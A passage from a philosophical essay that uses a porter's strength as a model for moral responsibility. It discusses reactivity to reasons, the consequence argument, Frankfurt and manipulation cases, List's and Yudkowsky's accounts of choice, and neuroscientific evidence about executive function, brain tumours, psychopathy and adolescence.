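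Coates and Swenson avoid some of this by measuring reactivity by how different things would have had to be for the person to react. In their example, Marcia has promised to collect you from the airport but is depressed and can't get herself off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Marcia would have got up for a fire or a million dollars, whereas Thomas might have got up if the film had been a little duller. Because Thomas would have reacted in a situation much closer to the actual one, Coates and Swenson conclude that he is more responsible and more to blame than Marcia. By this test, Marek is more like Thomas if a camera in the corridor would have stopped him, and more like Marcia if it would have taken something as drastic as a fire.

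Coates and Swenson measure receptivity separately, by the range of reasons a person notices and by how much sense the pattern makes. In one example, Alexandra, 14, and Davis, 37, have each robbed a shop. A visible camera would have deterred either of them, so they are about equally reactive in this respect, but Alexandra probably appreciates less of what is wrong with robbery. Coates and Swenson therefore think she is less responsible. They don't combine the two measures into one number or explain how to do so.

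Measuring by distance also has problems. In *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, Kaiserman (2023) criticises a similar idea in the work of the legal philosopher Michael Moore. In Kaiserman's example, Alan is on a diet but gives in and eats a slice of cake. He does not know that Becky has poisoned it and that she almost told him. So in a very similar possible situation, Becky tells Alan and he does not eat the cake. But how close she came to telling him has nothing to do with how able he was to keep to his diet. Coates and Swenson might reply that only differences in the causal chain that led to the act should count. They respond in the same way to the case of a neuroscientist who is ready to interfere with someone's decision but never does.

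Kaiserman also points out that someone may simply love cake. Possible situations in which this person refuses it are then remote, but the person may still be perfectly able to refuse. To deal with such cases, Kaiserman suggests comparing two distances:

degree of ability = distance to the nearest situation in which one chooses otherwise ÷ distance to the nearest situation in which one chooses otherwise and does so

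(Kaiserman's note has this fraction the other way up, but only this version has the properties described there, such as a maximum of 1.) Suppose the cake lover would choose to refuse only in situations at least 10 units away, and would succeed in the nearest of them. The score is 10 ÷ 10, or 1. Suppose someone else would choose to refuse in a situation only 2 units away but would eat the cake regardless, and the nearest situation in which they choose to refuse and succeed is 8 units away. They score 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If we had compared only the distances to the nearest successful refusals, we would have ranked these two people the wrong way round. Nobody knows how to measure these distances, so the numbers only illustrate the formula.

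Kaiserman would rather not rely on merely possible situations. On his account, people are responsible for an act to the extent that reasons for it, and the absence of reasons against it, contributed to causing it. Suppose a child resists eating a marshmallow now in order to get two later. If the child succeeds partly because of the promise and partly because nothing distracted them, they are only partly responsible for waiting. Whether or not this account is correct, Iris's 0.6 is a fact about her and not about any particular thing she did. If she read a guest's letters on Tuesday, she might be fully responsible for that or hardly responsible at all.

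### Fred and the fire

Mele also invented a case that tests weak reactivity. Fred has such severe agoraphobia, a fear of going out into public places, that he hasn't left his house for ten years, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire, and if his house had been burning that day, he would have gone out and attended the wedding. So there is a scenario in which he reacts to a sufficient reason. He is presumably also receptive, since he knows why he should attend. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he is, even if he is in no way responsible for his phobia.

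Fischer and Ravizza accept the implication but deny that it makes Fred blameworthy, since people can be responsible even for morally neutral acts. They also want to distinguish Fred, whose fear is strong but not irresistible, from someone with an irresistible urge or someone whose brain a manipulator is stimulating. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves their theory able to explain less about blame. If Fred isn't to blame, the obvious explanation is that only something as drastic as a fire would have moved him. So the *amount* of reactivity matters to blame, and weak reactivity doesn't measure it. Fischer and Ravizza more or less concede this when they suggest that facts about what it would take to move someone could help structure a theory of blameworthiness.

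They also defend the low standard more directly by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece". They think that if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to any. Kant argued similarly that a man who says his lust is irresistible would control himself if there were a gallows outside the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had satisfied it. The legal theorist Stephen Morse says much the same about addicts with a gun to their heads.

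Brink and Nelkin have two good replies to the claim that a person who can act on one reason can act on any. First, nobody thinks that receptivity works this way, since a person who can recognise one moral reason may be blind to others, and it is unclear why reactivity should be different. Second, the claim is psychological, and they see no support for it. An agoraphobic, for example, may be able to leave the house only when death is imminent.

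Physical abilities don't support the claim either. Suppose the porter, in terror, once heaved a 150 kg beam off a colleague. This shows that the porter's muscles can produce that much force in an emergency, but it would be foolish to hire the porter to lift 150 kg trunks. The threat of death likewise gives Fred something the wedding invitation doesn't, and we can't assume he could have managed without it.

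Weak reactivity therefore seems too weak, at least as a condition on blame. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring a reaction in more than one scenario, but not as rich a pattern as receptivity requires. Brink and Nelkin suggest that, when fear is the obstacle, we look at how the person copes with comparable fears, which would exclude Fred's fire. But someone still has to choose the threshold, as with the weightlifting trials.

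### Which reasons are moral

All these accounts face the earlier worry that a psychologist can't identify moral reasons without taking a moral view. To score Iris's receptivity, for example, the psychologist must already have decided that a guest's privacy is a reason not to read their letters. The term "sufficient reason" adds to the problem, because it implies that the reason was good enough to settle what she should do.

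The naturalist can reply that the psychologist only needs to know what Iris's community *counts* as a reason. A linguist can test whether someone speaks good Portuguese without thinking that Portuguese grammar is better than any other. Brink and Nelkin note that in British criminal law the insanity test has concerned whether defendants could recognise *criminal* wrongdoing, while American jurisdictions disagree about whether it should concern criminal or moral wrongdoing. A psychiatrist can investigate whether a defendant was able to know that the law forbade something, whatever the psychiatrist thinks of the law. Detecting what a community counts as a reason is likewise a skill that people can apply to new cases and that helps to explain what they do.

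But a skilled confidence trickster may be unusually good at recognising what other people count as reasons, while giving those reasons no weight in his own decisions. The naturalist could add that a receptive person must give them some weight when deciding what to do. Whether someone does this is still a psychological fact, though a harder one to observe.

Communities can also be wrong about moral reasons. Coates and Swenson compare Robert, a racist in the American South before the Civil War, with David, a racist today. They think Robert is blameworthy but less responsible than David, because he was less receptive to reasons for treating people of all races as equals. But Robert may have been very good at detecting what his white neighbours counted as reasons, and if that is the skill we are measuring, he might get a perfect score. To call him unreceptive, Coates and Swenson have to say that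 there were reasons his neighbours didn't recognise. The people those neighbours enslaved would certainly have said so, and they lived in the same place, so it isn't clear which community should set the test.

The naturalist can still say that, given a list of reasons, how well Robert detects and acts on them is a matter of fact. But choosing the list looks like a moral decision. Wallace might be able to accept that, since he builds fairness into his account. It is more of a problem for Wolf, because someone who reliably acts on the wrong list doesn't thereby have the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons.

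## Whether a fully caused agent has the ability

Genes, meals and training built the porter's muscles, and chemistry makes them contract. These causes explain how the porter can lift 100 kg, and nobody takes them as a reason to doubt the porter's strength. But many people would take a complete causal explanation of why the porter kept a guest's wallet as a reason to doubt that the porter is responsible.

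### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is the best-known attempt to say exactly what determinism takes away. In its standard version, "N*p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson, 2017) states the two rules the argument needs. Alpha is the rule that if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*. Beta is the rule that if N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*. For example, if nobody has a choice about the dam bursting, or about the village flooding if it does, then nobody has a choice about the flood.

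Suppose that the porter finds a wallet on Tuesday and keeps it. Let P be the fact that the porter keeps it, L the laws of nature, and P₀ a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people. The argument then has seven steps, which Information Philosopher gives in symbols:

1. Necessarily, if P₀ and L, then P. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P₀, then if L, then P. (This is step 1 rearranged.)
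3. N(if P₀, then if L, then P). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. N P₀. (Premise: the past is fixed.)
5. N(if L, then P). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N L. (Premise: the laws are fixed.)
7. N P. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

So nobody, including the porter, had any choice about whether the porter kept the wallet.

Which step a compatibilist should reject depends on what it means to have a choice about something. Having a choice about something might mean being able to cause it to be otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes a compatibilist view like this, on which the future is open because it depends on our choices, and our choices depend on our deliberation. We can't affect the past, because causes come before their effects. On this reading both premises are true, since nothing the porter does could cause the past or the laws to be different. But the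 conclusion is false, because the porter's decision kept the wallet in the porter's pocket, and a different decision would have returned it. The fault must therefore lie in Beta. The past caused the theft through the porter's decision, so having no control over the start of the causal chain doesn't imply having none later on.

Beta also has a problem independent of compatibilism. Bajić discusses a counterexample by Thomas McKay and David Johnson, usually told with a coin. Suppose that I could have tossed a coin but didn't. I had no choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, because I couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that I had no choice about the fact that it landed neither heads nor tails. But I did have a choice about that, because I could have tossed it.

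Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the definition of N. N*p* now means, roughly, that *p* is true and would still have been true if anyone had done any of the things they were able to do. *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) argues that the new version of the argument is logically valid. If it is, a compatibilist has to reject a premise, and David Lewis had already explained how in 1981. He argued that a person in a deterministic world may be able to do something such that, if they did it, some law would have been broken beforehand. This is different from being able to break a law or cause one to break, which would be incredible. If Lewis is right, step 6 is false under the new definition, but only in a harmless way. Van Inwagen replied that compatibilists would still have to believe in an ability to perform miracles.

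Van Inwagen also had a more general answer. According to Peped's *Extract 4*, a set of teaching notes, he thought that if an analysis of "can" makes the premises false, we should reject the analysis, because the premises are more plausible than it is. But someone could equally well be more confident that the porter could have returned the wallet than that Beta is valid or that step 6 is true.

The same argument applies to lifting. P can be any truth, so let it be that the porter slept through Tuesday afternoon and lifted nothing. The same steps lead to the conclusion that nobody had any choice about the porter's not lifting. If we inferred from this that the porter *couldn't* lift 100 kg that afternoon, we would be repeating the mistake of the Megarians, who thought that builders lose their ability whenever they stop building. An incompatibilist would do better to say that the argument concerns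 only the specific ability that we get by holding everything fixed. Under determinism, an ability in that strict sense has a success rate of 0 or 1, whether the ability is to lift or to be honest.

Determinism therefore doesn't seem to pose a special problem for responsible agency, because the general ability to act on moral reasons is as compatible with determinism as physical strength is. An incompatibilist can still claim that blame requires the strict ability to do otherwise, even though nobody requires that ability when judging whether someone is strong enough for a job.

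### Blame without alternatives

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In a version of his case adapted to the porter, a man named Black wants the porter to keep the wallet and has secretly put a device in the porter's brain. If the porter showed any sign of being about to hand the wallet in, the device would make the porter decide to keep it. But the porter shows no such sign and decides out of greed to keep the wallet, so the device never switches on. The porter couldn't have done otherwise, but most people who hear the story still blame the porter.

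If Frankfurt is right, we could accept step 7 of the consequence argument without giving up responsibility. His case also helps explain why Fischer and Ravizza ask what a person's actual *mechanism* would do. With the device waiting, the porter would have kept the wallet whatever reasons there were to return it. But the porter's ordinary deliberation, which actually led to the theft, might well have responded to a better reason.

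David Widerker and others have questioned how the sign works. If it guarantees what the porter will decide, the story already assumes something like determinism, and an incompatibilist needn't agree that the porter is to blame. If it is only a rough guide, the porter could have decided to return the wallet before the device could act, and so had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have replied with more elaborate devices, and the dispute continues.

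Vihvelin and Fara, who treat abilities as dispositions, think instead that the porter keeps the ability to return the wallet, and that the device only stands in the way of using it, like the safety switch on the live wire. I find this reply natural for strength, since a rope that would tighten only if the lifter reached for the bar doesn't make the lifter weaker.

 

### Two physical states and one state of mind

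In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List thinks that free will requires alternatives, intentional agency, and the causation of our actions by our mental states. In his view, compatibilists weaken the idea of alternatives when they say only that a person would have acted differently if the world had been a little different. List holds that we have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic, because a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

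A smaller version of List's toy model, applied to the porter, can illustrate this. At noon on Tuesday the porter is holding the wallet and torn about what to do. Call the porter's whole state of mind M, including every belief, desire and doubt. Many brain states could realise M, just as many arrangements of molecules can give a room the same temperature. Suppose two of these brain states, p1 and p2, differ only in the positions of a few ions.

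| Physical state at noon | State of mind at noon | What the porter does at 12:01 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | M | Hands the wallet in |
| p2 | M | Keeps the wallet |

The physics is deterministic because each physical state has only one possible future. But the psychological state M has two possible futures, so both acts are open at that level.

One objection is that the porter is in fact in one of these states, say p1, and only one act can follow from p1, so the other act seems possible only because we left out some information about the porter's brain.

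List replies that this doesn't contradict anything in the model. Determinism at the psychological level would mean that a person's psychological state fixes what they do next, and M doesn't fix this. The objector has only repeated the model's own assumption that the *physical* state fixes it. List adds that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject can't do without. Economists need unemployment in their explanations, although quantum mechanics doesn't mention it, and the human sciences likewise need people who choose between options. We also can't assume that physics settles the question because it is the lowest level. List and Marcus Pivato have described a coherent, though hypothetical, world with no lowest level, in which determinism and indeterminism alternate all the way down.

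List is right that M leaves both acts open, but it is less clear that this kind of openness matters for blame. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, points out that List counts an act as possible for an agent if it fits the agent's *psychological* past. An incompatibilist thinks that the physical past limits us too, so this definition assumes what List needs to prove. Birch proposes instead that a future is open to an agent only if it is both physically and psychologically possible. The consequence argument then works again if we add the premise that nobody has a choice about which physical states realise which states of mind. The initial state of the universe, the laws and this mapping together fix what the porter does.

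List says that such arguments make a category mistake by mixing levels. But Birch observes that List also mixes levels when he says that mental states depend on physical ones. Ordinary speakers do it too, for example when they say they can try to stop a virus from spreading but can't stop it from mutating. Birch admits that a compatibilist could reject the proposal about which futures are open. If so, List's model describes well what a compatibilist can believe, but it won't persuade anyone who isn't one already.

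The model may also make it seem to be luck that the porter was honest, because p1 and p2 don't differ in anything the porter believes or values. List answers that having several options is different from choosing at random, and that a choice is the agent's own if the agent intentionally endorses it, could have chosen something else, and would not have done it without that intention. This explains well enough how the porter's intention controls the act, but in the table, the ions settled which intention the porter would form.

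Now suppose the porter is so honest that M could lead only to returning the wallet. List could sensibly say that keeping it is still an available option, which the porter will never take. But "available" would then no longer mean that M can lead to either act, which is what the table was meant to show.

### Choice as part of the physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, discussed the same problem in a series of blog posts in June 2008. In *Thou Art Physics*, he suggests that people picture themselves and physics as competing causes, so that whatever physics determines, they cannot. He compares this to asking whether your hand picked something up or whether your fingers and thumb did. The porter's weighing of the reasons is part of the physics, and physics settles what happens to the wallet through that weighing.

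Yudkowsky calls his position "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and responsibility require at least some patches of determinism. Nobody could carry out a plan if their thoughts had no lawful connection with their actions. Hume said something similar about responsibility and necessity. The argument shows only that we need reliable causes, which need not be deterministic. A lifter who succeeds 93 times in 100 has plenty of control over the bar, and Robert Kane has argued that our reasons may cause our choices without making them certain. Strength needs reliable causes too, since a porter whose muscles contracted at random couldn't lift anything on purpose.

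Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, uses a simple planning program to explain what "could" means in a claim such as "the porter could have returned the wallet". The program starts with a situation, a goal and a set of actions, and builds a list of the situations it can reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the list. It has to treat all its actions as available, or it would have nothing to search. Even if the program is completely deterministic and will produce only one output, it can't skip the search, because the search determines that output.

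Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that marking a situation as reachable feels from the inside like "I could do that". On this account, "I could jump off the cliff" means that I would jump if I chose to. That can be true even if it is physically impossible for me ever to choose to. He contrasts "I could have a heart attack at any time", which is about probability, with "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to", which is about what I can do.

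*The Ultimate Source*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, argues that events have long causal histories and no single true cause, which would mean that the porter's upbringing was not the one real source of the theft. A large enough asteroid, for example, could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy by landing in the right place. And if a different upbringing had produced exactly the same brain, the same decision would have followed. To be the *sole* source of a decision, you would have to create your own character before you had one. Galen Strawson argues that because this is impossible, nobody is ultimately responsible, while Yudkowsky concludes that it never made sense to ask for it.

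This explains well why a determined agent has to deliberate as though several options were open, but it has gaps as an account of ability. "If I chose to" is the conditional analysis again, so it faces Lehrer's objection that a person may be unable to choose a red sweet even though they would take one if they chose to. The brain's list of reachable situations may also be wrong, as when a porter believes they could return the wallet tonight, not knowing that the lost-property office is locked. And a route planner has options in Yudkowsky's sense without being responsible for anything. Unlike the planner, the porter can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and this account of "could" doesn't explain what that ability requires.

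### The person in the armour

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied with a thought experiment. You wake up outside a burning school with children screaming inside. You are in a suit of metal armour that you are too weak to move, and its sensors and motors happen to be connected to parts of your brain that you aren't aware of and can't control. The armour runs away, carrying you with it. It seems absurd to blame you. But your brain caused the running, as it would have if you had been an ordinary coward, so the reader asked what the difference is between the two cases.

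An ordinary coward's running depends on what they care about and believe. If they had cared more about the children, or had remembered that there was a safe way in, they might have stayed to help. But in the armour, your legs would carry you away even if you decided to save every child in the building. The philosophers Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias use the word *bypassing* for cases like this, in which a person's actions don't depend on their beliefs, desires and decisions. Determinism doesn't involve bypassing, because it implies that your deliberation has causes, not that it has no effects.

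The reader answered that conscious thoughts have no effect in either case, and that ordinary people are deluded about this. If true, that would be a serious problem, but it is a separate claim about the brain and needs its own evidence. Determinism doesn't entail it, and it could be true in an indeterministic world.

Consciousness may not be the right place to draw the line. A porter who sees a child slip on the stairs and catches her without thinking deserves some credit, provided the reaction comes from concern for other people. But suppose the hidden parts of your brain in the armour were weighing the children's lives against the heat of the fire. Those parts would be responding to moral reasons, but it would be a stretch to call the result *your* decision if nothing you cared about could influence it. This is roughly why Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be the person's own.

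### The manipulation argument

Derk Pereboom's argument is harder to answer because the agent's mind isn't so obviously bypassed. Buckareff sets out the argument's four cases in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In each case, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons, and does so.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Without it, he wouldn't have.
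2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere later.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could explain why he would become responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

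Pereboom also stipulates that Plum meets the leading compatibilist conditions in every case. Plum acts from his own character, his deliberation responds to reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them, as Wallace requires. Pereboom therefore grants that a fully caused agent can have the ability at issue, but he denies that it is enough to make Plum responsible for the murder.

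A *hard-line* reply is to accept that the cases are alike and hold Plum responsible in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reasoning with a similar case from Alfred Mele. A goddess, Diana, creates a zygote that will grow into Ernie, knowing that thirty years later he will deliberate rationally and perform a particular act. Bert is an exact duplicate of Ernie with an ordinary origin. If there is no relevant difference between them, we could infer that Bert is unfree because Ernie is, or that Ernie is free because Bert is. Bert meets all the conditions we normally use for freedom, so it seems at least as reasonable to start with him. Yudkowsky would agree, since he thinks that a tyrant built by an alien to enslave millions would be as much to blame as any other tyrant, and the alien even more so.

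A *soft-line* reply looks for a relevant difference. Buckareff argues that in Case 1 Plum doesn't act intentionally, because the causal route to his decision runs through the intentions of other people who can guarantee the result. But this argument applies only to direct manipulation, so Pereboom could start from Case 2 instead.

Some evidence also bears on where our intuitions come from. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, asked people to rate characters who had caused a death. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug makes him want to kill someone. The ratings combined responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a scale from 1 to 7. In the last of seven experiments, a manipulator always intended to bring about the death through another person. The manipulated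 person's average rating was 5.42 when the manipulator changed their circumstances, and 3.63 when the manipulator bypassed their normal mental processes, for example by implanting a desire.

So we may excuse Plum in Case 1 mainly because the neuroscientists tampered with his reasoning, which nobody does in Case 4. Murray and Lombrozo also report that Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's own four cases and found that people's judgments about each differed significantly. This finding weakens Pereboom's argument, which relies on carrying our intuition about Case 1 through to Case 4. It doesn't prove him wrong, since people may be reacting to differences that don't matter.

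Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) offer a soft-line reply meant to cover indirect manipulation too. They use an interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving other influences alone, would change the second. Some causal links are more stable than others because they hold in a wider range of circumstances. They propose that the source of an act is the earlier cause with the most stable link to it.

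Suppose Ernie had been going to grow up in a different town, where the zygote Diana chose would not have led to the act. Diana would have foreseen this and made a different zygote that would have. Her intention is therefore more stably linked to the act than Ernie's own character is. Nothing in Bert's past would have adjusted in this way to make sure he acted as he did. If his parents had moved, the same remote causes might have led to something different, but his character and reasoning would have led to similar acts in many situations. So Bert is the source of what he does and Ernie isn't, although both are equally determined.

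A naturalist should like this reply, because scientists can investigate how stable a causal link is. But Pereboom has a variation in which a machine that came about by accident manipulates Plum. No one else's intention ensures the murder in that case, so Plum might count as its source, yet Pereboom thinks he is no more responsible than before. Hannah Tierney and David Glick (2020) object that Deery and Nahmias rely on two kinds of stability that can conflict, and that any way of resolving the conflict either gives the wrong verdict in some cases or undermines the reply to Pereboom.

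The reply also makes responsibility for an act less like strength. Ernie and Bert have identical brains, and they could lift the same weights whoever had designed them. They would also be equally good at recognising moral reasons and acting on them. But if Deery and Nahmias are right, Bert may be to blame for an act and Ernie not, because of something that happened before either was born.

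## What carries the ability, and whether it is one natural kind

The porter can lift 100 kg because of certain muscles, tendons and nerves. If the porter suddenly couldn't, a doctor might find which of them had torn. If responsible agency is an ability of the same general sort, something in the body should make it possible, as muscle does for lifting. The brain is the obvious candidate, but naming it isn't very informative, because the brain supports many other abilities too.

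### A minimal working set

In *Responsible Brains*, Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan (2018) propose that one could identify a network of brain regions as the seat of human responsibility. This network carries out the *executive functions*, the processes by which the brain manages its other processes. On their theory, a person needs a *minimal working set* of these functions to be fully responsible for an action, and someone who lacks it is only partly responsible or not responsible at all.

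In *Neuroscience and Normativity*, a later reply to critics, Hirstein (2021) lists the functions as attention, task switching, planning, inhibition, handling items in working memory, and monitoring one's own behaviour, perceptions, memories and emotions. A porter who finds a wallet might use nearly all of them. Noticing the guest's name inside and remembering it during a busy shift both take attention. The porter uses working memory to keep the guest's situation in mind while also thinking about the rent, inhibition to stop a hand already moving towards a pocket, task switching to put down the trunk, and planning to get to the lost-property office before it closes. If the porter starts to think that guests never miss small sums, monitoring allows the porter to notice how convenient that thought is.

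Hirstein and the other two authors accept that responsible people respond to reasons. The executive functions are their account of what makes this possible, much as muscles make lifting possible. The theory then sorts excuses by the state of the functions:

| Case | Executive functions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia with severe executive loss | Too weak to identify and correct false beliefs | Less than fully responsible |
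| Tourette's syndrome | Inhibition may be impaired | Perhaps not responsible for some apparent actions |
| A 17-year-old | Still developing | Less than fully responsible |
| Negligence | Available, but the person didn't use them | Can be responsible |
| Psychopathy with a working set | Sufficient, although guilt and empathy are weak | Responsible |

The legal defence of insanity also requires that the executive failure come from a mental illness. Lawyers may have good reasons for this requirement, but it would be odd as a claim about ability, because a porter with a wasted muscle can't lift the trunk whether or not a disease wasted it.

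One of the book's opening cases shows how the theory differs from a medical test. In 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, where the law excuses a defendant who was psychotic at the time. One team of psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. A second team diagnosed personality disorders without psychosis, and the judges preferred its report. On the executive theory, neither diagnosis would be decisive. Breivik spent months assembling a bomb that weighed over a ton, and left a second car near the target the night before, so his ability to plan was clearly largely intact. He also said that he belonged to a secret military order, though there is no evidence that it existed. Checking that belief would require a different executive function, and it is much harder to judge from outside whether he was able to do so. Someone may therefore have some of the required executive functions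 in excellent order and lack others, and the theory needs to say how much of each is "minimal".

### Whether the neuroscience adds anything

The legal theorist Stephen Morse argues in *Is Executive Function the Universal Acid?* (2022) that neuroscience currently contributes almost nothing to the psychological explanations that judgments of responsibility need, and that what it does contribute depends almost entirely on good psychology. To find the brain regions involved in inhibition, for example, researchers must already know what inhibition is and how to test for it. Morse also objects that scans show only that activity in a region is correlated with some behaviour, so it is imprecise to say that the region "enables" the behaviour.

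Hirstein replies that researchers are no longer limited to correlations. They can trace the fibres between regions, watch activity in one region precede activity in another, and compare these findings with the effects of injury. He concludes that we mostly understand how the brain's parts affect one another. That is a strong claim, but his narrower point that researchers can go beyond correlations seems right.

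He also argues that complete knowledge of a defendant's mind would matter a great deal to a verdict, and that knowing about the mind *is* knowing about the brain, so knowing about the brain matters too. He asks where this argument goes wrong, and the error is probably in the second step. A letter is nothing but ink on paper, yet a chemist's report on the ink may not help someone who wants to know what the message is.

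Lifting suggests a compromise in which we identify an ability by what people do and use anatomy to explain their failures. People could tell who was strong by asking them to lift things long before anyone understood muscle. Anatomy becomes useful when somebody fails and we want to know why. We can't tell whether Marek, the porter who noticed nine reasons and acted on two, couldn't act on the others or didn't care to. Hirstein hopes that neuroscience will eventually help with such questions, including when a person can inhibit an impulse and whether strong anger is as hard to resist as strong fear. A reliable answer would give us information that the hotel's records don't contain. But it would have to be about Marek in particular, and most brain research compares averages between groups.

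Another critic, Dennis Patterson, asked whether brain research shows anything about adolescents that we couldn't learn by watching them. Hirstein answers that it describes their weaknesses more exactly. Their decisions lag behind their reasoning when emotion is involved, and on tests of risky choice they perform much like a well-known patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Morse could fairly point out that such tests are psychological.

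Coppola (2021), in *We are More Than our Executive Functions*, objects instead that the set leaves out an essential emotional capacity. On Coppola's view, people keep to moral standards partly because they can *feel* what their actions mean to others, which planning and inhibition don't enable them to do. Some people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, can still say what they are doing and that it is wrong, but no longer respond to its emotional significance. Hirstein concedes in a footnote that the book neglects emotion, apart from saying that executive functions regulate it. He adds that emotion and cognition depend on closely connected but anatomically separate brain processes, so we can still diagnose a problem as emotional or cognitive.

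Coppola also doubts that a missing set would settle an insanity plea. American states disagree about whether the M'Naghten rule concerns legal or moral wrongs, and lawyers disagree about whether "knowing" that an act is wrong takes more than being able to say the right words. A court can't determine which of these the law should require by measuring someone's executive functions. The same objection would apply to measuring emotion, so it doesn't favour Coppola's list over the original one.

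### A tumour that came back

*Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes the case of a 40-year-old teacher who had long been interested in pornography but reported no earlier attraction to children. He began to collect child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him choose treatment instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes.

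Surgeons removed the tumour and the behaviour stopped. He completed a treatment programme and about seven months later went home to his family. The following year his headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back, and the urges went away when surgeons removed it again.

The patient's behaviour appeared, disappeared, reappeared and disappeared again along with the tumour. This pattern is much harder to dismiss as coincidence than a single co-occurrence would be, so it is good evidence that the tumour helped to cause what he did. It is weaker evidence that he *couldn't* have done otherwise. He had gone to some trouble to hide his activities because he knew that other people would find them unacceptable, which takes planning and monitoring, and he said that his desire for pleasure had overridden his restraint. The tumour may have weakened his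 inhibition, strengthened or produced the desire, or both, and the order of events doesn't show which.

The case also shows why we need to specify what counts as a *working set*. Most of this man's executive functions worked well enough for him to keep secrets, but one, inhibition, failed badly in one area of his life. He may have met the minimum if it is a general level, but he probably didn't if we assess inhibition separately for each kind of temptation.

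More recently, *White Matter Disconnection in Acquired Criminality* (Kletenik and colleagues, 2025) looked for a pattern across such patients by comparing 17 people who began committing crimes after brain damage with 706 people whose brain damage led to other symptoms. The crimes were most strongly associated with damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links regions involved in emotion with regions involved in decisions. This gives Coppola some support, since the damage is to the connection between the two things that Hirstein wanted to diagnose separately. But 17 is a small number, and these patients were included because they had offended, so the comparison can't show how many people with the same damage never break the law.

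### Whether psychopathic offenders know what is wrong

The patient with the tumour knew that his behaviour was wrong. Some researchers have suspected that people with psychopathy, who show little guilt or empathy, lack this knowledge. The usual test compares *moral* wrongs, such as hitting another child, with *conventional* wrongs, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine.

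Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, gave a test of this kind to ten psychopathic patients and ten others in British high-security hospitals. The psychopathic patients largely failed to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, and they mentioned the victim's suffering less often when they explained their answers. Blair had expected them to treat moral wrongs as conventional, but they treated conventional wrongs as moral, saying that these would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules, which patients in a high-security hospital would have reason to do.

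Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, and told them in advance how many of the acts other people had judged to be wrong even without a rule against them, so the prisoners couldn't do well by calling every act wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but intelligence and some of the separate traits that make up the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

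The larger study is better evidence because of its size and because it dealt with the most likely way of faking. But it measures only whether a prisoner can work out what *other people* regard as morally wrong, which a confidence trickster can also do. The result therefore counts against excusing psychopathic offenders because they don't know the rules, but it doesn't show whether they can care about what the rules protect.

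The same gap appeared in the trial of Brian Dugan, another of the opening cases in Hirstein and colleagues. Dugan raped and murdered a ten-year-old girl in Illinois in 1983. Kent Kiehl, a co-author of the prison study, examined him before his sentencing in 2009 and scored him at 38 out of 40 on the standard psychopathy checklist. The defence argued that Dugan couldn't control his impulses. The prosecution's experts answered that a scan made 26 years after a crime is poor evidence of a person's state of mind at the time, and the jury voted for the death penalty. On the theory in *Responsible Brains*, Dugan's responsibility depends on whether he could have made his conduct conform to the law without the help of guilt or empathy. If moral feeling is part of the ability, as Coppola thinks, that test is incomplete.

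### Reasoning matures before restraint

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain oneself in exciting, upsetting or risky situations. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, while psychosocial maturity did so only after 18.

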